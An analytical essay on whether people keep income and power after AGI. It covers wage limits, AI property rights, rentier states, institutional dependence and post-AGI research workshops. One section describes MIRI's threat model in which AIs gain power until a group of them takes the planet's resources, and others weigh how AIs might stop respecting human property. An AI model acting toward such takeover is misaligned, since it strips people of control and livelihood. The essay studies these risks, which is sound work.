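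Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. From this he proves that a worker's wage can't stay above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, which is the 8 per cent limit in the example above. AI ends up doing some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep other kinds of work to themselves, perhaps hospitality or live performance, but only because that work earns too little for a machine to be worth using.

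Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of an old argument that a superintelligence might trade with people much as people might trade with ants. Trade continues in the model, but the AI side of the economy becomes so large that it produces both widgets and reports and sets their prices, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

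Restrepo compares the computing power of brains and computers. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. In 2023, all the world's computers together performed about 10²¹, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. By that measure, human labour would stay scarce for a long time. But a program may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and then the limit on wages would take effect much sooner.

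How wages change also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful but an algorithm is missing, a group of workers can earn high pay until someone finds the algorithm, and then their wages drop suddenly.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than they did before AI, because they could always separate from the AI economy and produce as they used to. Korinek and Suh's workers lose most of their pay because their model has a different starting point. Those workers begin with machines that make them more productive, and lose that advantage once it is more profitable to use the machines to replace people. Their wage then falls to what they would earn with no machines at all. Restrepo's workers start with only their labour, so they have no such advantage to lose.

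Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources. A village that gave up AI would still need land, fuel and tractors, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. A farmer who owns her fields would benefit from that, but a tenant might not.

### The horse comparison

Wages can fall too low to live on, as happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and lorries didn't do every job better. Horses must have kept a comparative advantage in something, but for most of them that work was worth less than their feed and stabling.

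Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, and these differences matter more than skill. A horse's owner decided whether to keep it and whether to breed another. A person whose labour is worthless may still own a house, a pension and some shares, and can vote to tax people who own more. Many retired people already live well without selling their labour.

However, most people couldn't retire on what they own. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. For them, the difference from horses depends mostly on political power. The better-off half would have something to live on if they kept their property and it held its value.

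### Whether property would stay safe

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people need their neighbours to respect property, but not to want their skills or share their values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time if robots settled their own disputes under the same law that protected people.

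*The case for AI property rights* uses the example of Alaska to explain why the robots would keep to that law. Alaska's private and state wealth comes to roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. They don't, mainly because every other owner in America would then worry about being next, and people would stop investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if people produced nothing.

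This argument works only if there are many AIs that can't fully trust one another. A single dominant AI would have no other AIs to frighten. A group of AIs might also agree on a rule that protected only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that people never respected the property of dodos, and often ignored that of people from other cultures.

*The case for AI property rights* replies that AIs can negotiate with people, whereas animals can't. It adds that very unequal parties within one legal system usually leave each other's property alone, as Amazon does with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Its clearest example of total expropriation is Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the native population in the 19th century and removed the rest. It concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one, so a slow transition would be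 safer because it would give AIs time to become part of existing law.

Yet a legal system can exclude people and remain stable. English law allowed married women little property of their own until the late 19th century while protecting their husbands' property well, and men did not worry that they would lose their own rights next. A rule that only AIs can own property would be just as easy to understand, so fear of setting a precedent protects people less than the Alaskan example suggests.

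Trade might give AIs another reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that humans and AIs would both gain more from repeated deals than from conflict. But as *The case for AI property rights* notes, they assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. If an hour of human labour is worth $0.08, AIs would lose little by doing without it.

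All of this concerns AIs that act for themselves. If people or companies own every AI, ordinary property law determines who gets the income, and the threat to a pensioner's savings comes from other people.

### Whether owners would keep their share

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects human owners of capital to fall behind even if nobody steals their property. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before industrialisation but lost most of its importance in industrial countries within 100 to 200 years. Growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and often from new firms in which outsiders could not easily buy shares. Landowners also couldn't tell what a mill would earn on a given site, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture the profit.

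In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud uses the same example. The English aristocracy had land and connections, and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud believes it even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

British landowners' share of national income fell during industrialisation, as Allen found, but those with coal under their fields or houses on them did very well, and the Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. An earl who bought railway shares could gain from industrialisation even as it weakened other earls. The precedent therefore mainly shows that landowners slowly lost relative position, though many remained comfortable.

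Millidge himself expects something similar. People might become far richer than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Suppose people own everything at first, but newcomers capture half of the gains on people's wealth. People's wealth then grows by half each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, people are about 58 times as rich but own less than 6 per cent of an economy that is 1,024 times as large. With growth of 18 per cent a year, this would take about 40 years.

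They might lose control even sooner. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge thinks this gap would be far wider if AI ran the company.

Humanity as a whole loses its share if the newcomers are AIs that can own and reinvest what they earn. If they are human entrepreneurs, people still own everything, although an ordinary saver may fall behind. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AI populations that can trade and support themselves, and sees little commercial reason to build them. This conflicts with the proposal to give AIs property rights. Those rights would give AIs a stake in the law, which could make theft less likely, but they would also let AIs compete with people for ownership, which could make dilution of the human share more likely.

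A shrinking share would affect people's living standards once the economy ran short of something they need. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period of cheap goods, followed by competition with machines for land or energy. An acre that feeds a family might then earn far more as the site of a data centre. A family that owned the acre could keep it or sell it for a fortune, but a family on a fixed income might be unable to pay the rent. Duvenaud calls this one of the vaguer parts of his argument and accepts that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

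Inequality between people could also become permanent. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that once AI does all the work, everyone will have equally good investment advice and earn the same return, so today's distribution of wealth will stay fixed. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives reasons to expect the gap to widen instead. Rich people save a larger share of their income, and large funds have earned higher returns, as the biggest American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. In either case, someone who starts with no capital and can't earn a wage can get capital only as a gift or through the state.

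### What transfers would need

A country that produces $80,000 per person each year and pays everybody $20,000 spends a quarter of its output on the payment. If AI raises output tenfold, which would take about 14 years at 18 per cent growth, the same payment takes 2.5 per cent. Transfers could therefore be easy to afford after a boom. They are hardest to afford if AI replaces wages without raising output much, because the country would then have to find about a quarter of its output on top of what it spends on schools and hospitals.

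Rich countries get about half their tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, which people pay mostly out of wages. As labour's share of income fell, governments would need to tax profits, land or computing instead, and these may be in another country. In the Philippines, for example, call centres and similar businesses employ well over a million people. If software in American data centres took over their work, the Philippines would lose the wages, and the United States could tax most of the profits.

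The payment would also have to follow the cost of living. Over time, a fixed $20,000 would buy more software but perhaps less housing. Linking the payment to national output would protect people better against rising land and energy prices.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its earnings. Alaska does something like this with oil. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A public stake in computing would be cheaper to buy early than after a boom. Going by Korinek and Suh's model, computing may also earn exceptional returns in the first years, while it is scarce.

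The alternative is to keep wages up by limiting automation. Korinek and Suh consider reserving "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, for people, and find that wages can keep growing if enough jobs are reserved. They also simulate a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, it doesn't need to act until year 14, and wages then grow instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost all of what full automation would have produced. If the loss reached 99 per cent, a 1 per cent tax on the fully automated economy's output would raise as much as the restricted economy's entire output.

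On economic grounds, transfers eventually become much better than protected jobs. But workers whose jobs the law reserves for people can still withhold their labour, while people who live on transfers have only their votes as leverage. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect votes to count for less as AI replaces human labour.

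## Whether institutions would still serve people they no longer need

A government that loses an election leaves office because officials count the votes honestly, soldiers obey the winner, and much of the country would stop work if the loser tried to stay. All of this depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. According to step 4 of the argument for danger, their refusal will stop mattering once AI does their work, and institutions will gradually stop serving them.

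### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues observe that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, and they give two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to contribute. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate, because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

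A baker makes bread that ordinary people like because they can pay for it, and they can pay because somebody needs their work. If most income went to the owners of AI, firms would produce more for those owners and for each other. AI could also make existing abuses worse. A gambling company today needs staff to design its offers, and some will refuse to target addicts or will talk to a newspaper. An AI that does as the company asks would do neither, and might be better at the job.

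Ideas have also needed people to survive, so those that destroy their followers, such as a sect's instruction to stop eating, tend to die out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting the people exposed to it. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University has studied an early form of this, in which AI-generated text influences what people write, and their writing in turn influences the AI. This loop can entrench a particular belief or practice, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

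The state depends on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. It could replace all three by taxing AI companies, processing claims with software and policing with machines.

Competition pushes institutions to make these replacements even if nobody wants the overall result. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to resist in the others. When factories poisoned rivers, voters got laws passed against it, and when governments lied, newspapers exposed them. In each case people used one institution to restrain another. If the economy, culture and the state all came to depend less on people together, people would have no institution left to restrain the others. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence events, and eventually to feed themselves.

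The argument applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. It would therefore still apply if researchers solved the alignment problem in its usual sense, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

A hypothetical democracy of ten million people raises $200 billion a year, half of it from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about $8 billion, or 4 per cent of its yearly revenue, and close its hospitals and ports. Twenty years later, the state raises $500 billion a year. Four AI companies pay $100 billion each, and taxes on wages bring in only $10 billion. A month-long strike would now cost less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, and the ports would keep working. If one of the companies left, the state would lose a fifth of its income.

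The companies then ask for cheaper electricity, which would mean higher bills for households. The energy minister has an obvious reason to side with the companies. Households can protest, but they learn about the dispute mostly from AI assistants run by the four companies. Few civil servants are left to leak the minister's plans. Voters can still elect a party that promises to reverse the decision, but the new government would depend on the companies' software to work out what a reversal would cost.

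The companies' position is weaker than it looks, though. Like an oil field, a data centre is hard to move once built, and Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent without driving the industry away. The government could also play the four companies off against each other or buy a stake in them. The companies' best threat is to build their next data centre abroad, since software can serve customers from almost anywhere.

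A government that prevailed over the companies could still endanger its citizens. If it controlled the machines that collect taxes and police the streets, it could ignore both the companies and voters. Whether rulers treat people worse once they stop needing them is partly a historical question.

### Rowers, serfs and conscripts

*Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, is about how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states. A state organised badly for the wars of its time loses territory or copies a stronger rival, so a form of government can spread because it helps states win wars, whether or not it is good to live under. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, MacInnes argued in a talk on his work with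 Dafoe that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens.

Military technology has sometimes worked in people's favour. In the fifth century BC, Athens relied on warships that each had about 170 rowers, most of them poor. An anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more power, because they rowed the ships. In February 1918, during a war that needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the world wars raised taxes on the rich much more than those that did not.

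But being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the state needs. If they can't, the state may force them to work. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants permanently to the land, partly because the army relied on cavalrymen who lived off the peasants' labour. From 1705 Peter the Great conscripted peasants for life, and with this army he defeated Sweden. The Russian state needed its serfs at least as much as Athens needed its rowers. But the rowers were mostly free men who gathered in one city and could refuse to sail, while the serfs lived scattered across estates they could not legally leave.

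A better test of step 4 is what happens when a state stops needing people. The United States had about 12 million people in its military in 1945 and has about 1.3 million today. It ended conscription in 1973, and most other rich democracies later did the same. None of them took the vote away from men they no longer needed as soldiers. Top tax rates fell, but public spending on pensions and health care kept growing. So rights that people may have won partly through military service survived for half a century after the service ended. This doesn't settle the matter, because states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

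### Whether competition would force states to abandon people

Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, replied to MacInnes at the same event. He used evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive when successful ones spread, to argue that under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing, there are equilibria in which states preserve their citizens' welfare.

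A simple example, which isn't Patell's model, illustrates why the number of states might matter. Suppose two rivals each spend generously on their citizens. If one cuts this spending to buy weapons, the other notices and does the same, and both end up with poorer citizens and no military advantage. Because both know this, neither has much reason to start. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping up its spending for a decade, the chance that both do is about 90 per cent. With twenty states, the chance that all do is about 36 per cent, and a single state's cuts may lead the rest to follow.

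The result is encouraging if two powers dominate AI, but states won't necessarily reach a good equilibrium just because one exists. Rulers also have to want their citizens to be well off.

In his keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the more general question of whether cooperative groups can survive against agents that put everything into copying themselves and consuming resources. Schaeffer (2025) reports in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of disadvantage. Making AI safe may take longer or cost more, and good values may themselves rule out some profitable actions.

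Small costs can add up if growth continues for long enough. Suppose one group reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while another spends a little on looking after people and grows by 18 per cent. If they start equal, the second group has about 30 per cent of their combined total after 50 years and about 3 per cent after 200.

However, the cost of supporting people could fall as a share of output. In the earlier example of a $20,000 payment to everyone, it fell from 25 to 2.5 per cent of output as the economy grew tenfold. A rival with the same output that paid its citizens nothing would have a third more to spend on weapons and computers before that growth, but only about 2.6 per cent more after it. States would therefore face less competitive pressure to let people starve as their economies grew, unless land or energy became very expensive.

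Keeping people in charge could become a greater disadvantage over time. A state whose committee takes a week to approve an order can compete with an enemy whose committee is equally slow, but it might lose a war against one whose AI decides in a second. Competition therefore threatens people's influence more than their income, because a state could stay competitive while paying its citizens well and never consulting them.

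### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent for states that would get most of their income from AI.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that models process), describes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil and leave most of their citizens in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but most Saudi and Omani citizens are not. Their governments have spent oil money on free health care, subsidies and many public jobs. But these citizens lack political power, and cannot vote their rulers out.

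| State | What it lives on | What happened to people's political power |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil, but also high taxes on work and spending | Already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still one |
| Timor-Leste | Mostly oil and gas money since soon after independence in 2002 | Voters have changed the government several times |
| Venezuela | Mostly oil for much of the past century | Democratic from 1958, then increasingly authoritarian after 1999 |
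| Kuwait | Almost entirely oil | Elected parliament from 1963, which the emir suspended in 2024 for up to four years |

Norway is the best-known success, but it is a poor test because its government never stopped needing taxpayers. It saves most of its oil income in a fund, and withdrawals pay for only about a fifth to a quarter of the state budget. Timor-Leste is a harder case for step 4. Its people are poor and its state depends heavily on oil and gas, yet governments have left office after losing elections. However, its democracy is only about 24 years old, and Venezuela's lasted about 40 years before it ended.

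Studies of many countries disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross found that dictatorships with oil have been less likely to become democracies, at least since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. He found much weaker evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, using records back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy. If Ross is right, the pattern resembles what happened after conscription ended. People who aren't needed have trouble winning political power but can often keep power they already have, so an AI transition would be less dangerous for people in an established democracy such as Norway than for people in an autocracy such as Saudi Arabia.

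The Gulf states also contradict the simplest version of step 4, in which the state looks after whoever does the work. In Qatar nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few rights. The economy needs citizens' work much less, yet they live comfortably. The ruling family treats them well because they belong to the political community, and probably also because they could cause trouble.

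Saudi Arabia showed how much that second reason can matter. In early 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not need more workers, but he had good reason to avoid a revolt. Even an oil state has this reason, because it needs human soldiers and police. AI could replace them as well as other workers, so judging by the oil states may lead us to underestimate the risks in a state that lives on AI.

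### If AI stops near human level

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. When hard-line communists tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed. Replacing human soldiers with machines that always obey their commanders would remove even this unreliable safeguard.

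AI could replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers without exceeding human ability, so step 4 applies even if progress stops near human level. But people would be much better able to respond. They could still understand what an AI had done and why, if they took the time. Auditors could learn the systems' usual tricks, and courts could develop rules for them over decades, as they did for companies. Cultural lag would shrink because institutions could catch up once AI stopped advancing. A slow transition could then make a lasting difference by giving people time to write these protections into law while they still had leverage.

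There is no obvious reason for AI to stop at human level. Computers passed people at chess long ago, and their progress didn't slow at that point. Jedlička notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress did stop, the most likely causes would be cost, a missing idea or a law, and only a law would be much use as a permanent limit.

### If AI keeps improving

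The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks slow development would very likely end in catastrophe too. It argues this in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page summarises the position as "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways."

On this view, AI research might stall for six years until somebody has a critical insight, which might take another six years to mature. But AI would then keep improving, and people could not improve themselves indefinitely to keep up. AIs would gain more and more power until some group of them could take the planet's resources, and people could not reverse the situation after that. The outcome would depend on whether some part of that group cared deeply about people being happy, healthy and free.

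MIRI's claim is stronger than that of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes institutions gradually ceasing to serve people. Changing the institutions could in principle stop that process. In MIRI's account, even good institutions eventually face AIs that could overpower them.

MIRI is right that slowness alone wouldn't make such a world stable. A law that people enforce protects them only while they can detect and punish violations. If AI's abilities keep growing and people's don't, any fixed inspection system eventually fails.

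Slower progress can change the outcome if people use the extra time to research how to make AI care about them. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable method. Their chance of success is about 23 per cent over five years and about 79 per cent over thirty. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be close to zero if researchers can't solve the problem by working on weaker systems. The claim that slower progress only delays the outcome therefore depends on this research being unlikely to succeed, as well as on AI continuing to improve.

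*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safeguards by simulating a government that increasingly lets AI set its priorities. Visible crises take up the government's attention, and its long-term planners leave or move to emergency work. Because it has lost their expertise, it relies on AI even more. Below a certain level of human capacity, rebuilding becomes impractical. Without safeguards, the simulated government reaches that level after 15 to 20 years. Giving people a way to contest decisions and reserving a minimum share of attention for important problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years.

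These dates are weak evidence because they come from feedback loops that Sahoo wrote into the model. The threshold is still plausible. If an audit office lets its last experienced auditors retire, it has nobody to train new ones or to judge whether the software it bought instead is any good.

### Whether aligned AI could represent people

AI could also strengthen people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to act for people in negotiations and politics. In the imaginary state above, a household's delegate could read the electricity proposal on the day it came out, work out what it would add to the household's bill, and organise an objection with a million other delegates. Many people lose political fights today because they never hear about a decision or can't afford a lawyer, and good delegates would largely remove those handicaps.

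A delegate can't create leverage that its client doesn't have, just as a perfect lawyer is little help against a government that ignores the courts. The delegate might also run on a computer belonging to one of the companies in the dispute, and the company could give its own negotiator far more computing power. Delegates would therefore be most useful early on, while people still have votes and strikes to coordinate.

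Even people with good advice might not prevent disempowerment, because each firm may see where events are leading and still be unable to stop alone. But advisers could help with this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats could broker agreements between rivals who now fail to agree because bargaining takes too long or neither side trusts the other's information. They also point out that competition has historically benefited people greatly by lowering prices and favouring useful ideas. They accept that this could reverse once people are no longer needed, with people gradually and voluntarily handing influence to AI.

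### Whether law and votes can outlast economic need

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people a state supports without needing their work. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by at least the highest of price inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Pensioners got this promise because they vote in large numbers. Families and governments also support severely disabled people who will never earn a wage, partly because voters think it would be shameful not to.

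These examples show that economic usefulness isn't the only reason institutions look after people. But pensioners are also the parents of people the state does need, workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and no country has had an electorate made up entirely of retired people.

British aristocrats kept legal power for decades after their economic dominance had faded. The House of Lords, whose members were mostly hereditary peers, could block laws that the elected House of Commons had passed. It lost this veto in 1911, two years after it rejected a budget that taxed the rich, though the peers kept their votes in the weakened chamber. The law had preserved their influence until they used it against something that a more powerful group badly wanted.

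A society with AI would still need a way to enforce court orders against a government that ignored them. Some human police and soldiers may refuse to help such a government, but if machines replaced them, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines followed. A state could build the machines to refuse commands that a court has ruled unlawful, and divide control of them so that no single minister could change this. It could also keep enough people in the armed forces, the courts and the tax office for their refusal to matter.

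Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have and limiting AI's role in important decisions. Sahoo wants governments to reserve some decisions for human deliberation, protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead, and limit how far money can buy political influence. Such rules slow a state down, so it would face pressure to drop them if its rivals had none.

### Whether people and AI could reach tolerable terms

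Very unequal parties can live together without sharing all their aims. Luxembourg has survived for generations beside neighbours that could conquer it in a day, because those neighbours gain from trade and treaties and because its allies would object to an attack. But stronger states conquered small ones much more often before 1945, and Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars. Such coexistence lasted only when strong states had reasons to restrain each other.

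AIs might also have values that people would recognise. Beren Millidge, who gave a talk called "When does competition lead to recognisable values?" at a workshop in December 2025, pointed out that people share many of their values with other animals. If competition among animals repeatedly produced care for offspring and cooperation within groups, competition among AIs might produce similar values. But chimpanzees, which care for their young and cooperate, also kill chimpanzees from neighbouring groups. Recognisable values would protect people only if AIs counted people as part of their own group.

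### What the post-AGI workshops proposed

Four of the six researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, including Kulveit and Duvenaud, organised a workshop on these questions on 14 July 2025. They hoped to learn which good equilibria are stable, "if any", as they put it in the announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. The speakers proposed parts of an answer, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute summarises:

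- Richard Ngo suggested healthy relationships between unequals, such as parents and children, as a model for living with much more powerful beings.
- Jacob Steinhardt wanted to create large collections of examples in which AI behaves well, so that future models learn good values by default.
- Aviv Ovadya considered how democracies could adapt, including through AI delegates and new ways to coordinate large numbers of people.
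- Beatrice Erkers described one future in which countries agree to limit AI that acts on its own and keep AI as a tool, and another in which technology develops in a decentralised way.

Ngo's comparison needs adjusting, because children become their parents' equals. People living alongside AI that keeps improving would be more like ageing parents who depend on their adult children. Such relationships can go well, but this relies on affection the children formed long before, so Steinhardt's question about how AIs acquire values becomes more urgent. The tool-only future avoids the problem by not building such AIs, but it would last only as long as countries kept to the agreement.

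Duvenaud was not persuaded, and concluded that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He didn't think doom was certain, but he described the best available plan as roughly to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He also worried that holding a workshop might mislead outsiders into thinking experts had the problem under control.

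After the second workshop, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, one of the organisers was slightly more hopeful. Nobody yet had a good account of how the world could be pleasant for people after AGI, but the participants seemed to be converging on some useful ways to think about it. The organiser noted that stability depends on both economics and how ideologies develop, and that governments might become so powerful that revolution is impossible.

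The question was still open when the organisers announced a third workshop, to be held in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked whether any equilibria preserve human values that don't help in competition. The programme included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Seb Krier on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". Krier's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle conflicts by bargaining if reaching a deal takes little enough time and money.

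The lack of a convincing proposal is a reason for concern, but only weak evidence that no stable arrangement exists. Few people have worked on the problem, and Duvenaud calls the field undeveloped. Nobody in 1750 could have described a modern welfare state either, but the people who built it could go on strike, an advantage that people living alongside human-level AI might lack.

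## Whether society would resist, adapt or set the pace

Workers won much of the welfare state by striking, voting and alarming governments, and people who feel threatened by AI may do the same. Step 5 of the argument for danger holds that neither this kind of resistance nor deliberate pacing will correct the course in time. The case against the transition and the case against the outcome both depend on this step.

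### Feedback in both directions

Jedlička objects that accounts of slow decline, such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, include only positive feedback, which makes a change grow, and omit negative feedback, which holds it back. For example, people who lose their jobs also vote, strike and look for someone to blame, which might frighten a government into restricting the technology.

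He describes several social mechanisms that could redirect a trend. One is interpretation, in which people act on their beliefs about a technology and can make those beliefs come true. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The same could happen to a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. If medical schools had listened, hospitals would now be short of radiologists and would need AI to read many of their scans, whether or not it read them well.

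Beliefs also create alliances, and Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs, money or power depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Personal experience could strengthen either side, since someone who grew up with an AI companion may want to defend it, while someone who feels watched and managed by software may rebel. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to go in different directions because their institutions differ so much. A disaster in one might then serve as a warning to the others.

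A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI transforms the world so quickly that the past stops being a useful guide. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in social life caused by people expecting such a point. It happens when people's reactions grow strong enough to change how others develop, use or govern AI. It could come years before the technological singularity, or prevent it, which would make the prediction of runaway AI self-defeating.

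That weakens step 5, but it isn't necessarily good news. Fear could produce a sensible law, but it could also produce sabotage or a government that uses AI surveillance against its critics. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades, and that we may overrate past recoveries because we descend from the survivors. He also doesn't specify which mechanism would win under which conditions. His criticism makes it seem less likely that people would slide into powerlessness without resisting, but it doesn't show what would happen if they did resist.

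Resistance also needs leverage, and the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 had very little. Parliament made the offence punishable by death in 1812, and the machines stayed. In 2023 about 11,500 American screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and won a contract that prevents studios from forcing them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and the strike would have cost the studios much less if software could have written good ones. People can therefore resist most effectively before AI can do their work, but that is also when the fewest of them feel threatened.

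### The slow arrival of factory law

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the best-known account of successful resistance in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He described a 19th-century "double movement" in which markets spread to labour, land and money, and people pushed back with factory laws, trade unions, public health measures and tariffs. Nobody had to coordinate these efforts, because markets hurt many different groups.

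Britain took decades to regulate its textile mills. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. An act of 1802 limited the hours of apprentices in the mills, but it relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it, and mill owners mostly ignored it. In 1833, 62 years after Cromford opened, Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created the first professional inspectorate, with four inspectors for about 3,000 mills. In 1847 it limited the working day to ten hours for women and teenagers.

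Few factory workers could vote in these years, but they campaigned alongside clergymen, doctors and Tory landowners, some of whom had their own disputes with the manufacturers. So the correction came partly because powerful people disagreed. That gives some hope for AI, since banks, hospitals, newspapers and armies don't all have the same interests as AI companies. The hope would be weaker if a few companies came to control most of these institutions.

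Polanyi thought the speed of a change could matter as much as its direction. Tudor and early Stuart governments failed to stop landlords enclosing common land, but he argued that they slowed enclosure enough for many displaced families to find another living. He also traced the fascism of the 1930s to a deadlock between markets and the movements against them. His history supports Jedlička because it suggests that people will resist and that their resistance can itself become a catastrophe.

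Modern states can act much faster than Georgian Britain could. But even if they needed only six years instead of 62, AI's time horizon would double 18 times by then if it kept doubling every four months, as it has recently. Pacing is an attempt to avoid relying on a late correction.

### What a slower start could teach

In the economic models of speed discussed earlier, the main reason for slower adoption is the losses of displaced workers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason: slower adoption gives society time to find out whether a technology is dangerous.

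In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't go back. For example, it may be impossible to get chatbots out of secondary schools even after evidence that they harm learning. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will eventually come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Every year without one is mildly good news, so μ falls:

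dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability, μ, that there will be a disaster. They assume that a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, so its annual rate, λ, is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous sectors should wait until μ is low.

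One might expect a technology that improves faster to deserve faster adoption everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite when the possible damage is large. Putting the numbers from their example into their formula gives these dates:

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous sector should adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Most dangerous sector should adopt | Year 43 | Year 59 |

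The faster technology is worth using sooner where it is fairly safe. But a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so people in dangerous sectors need to be more certain it is safe before they adopt it. They lose relatively little by waiting, because most of the gains lie far in the future.

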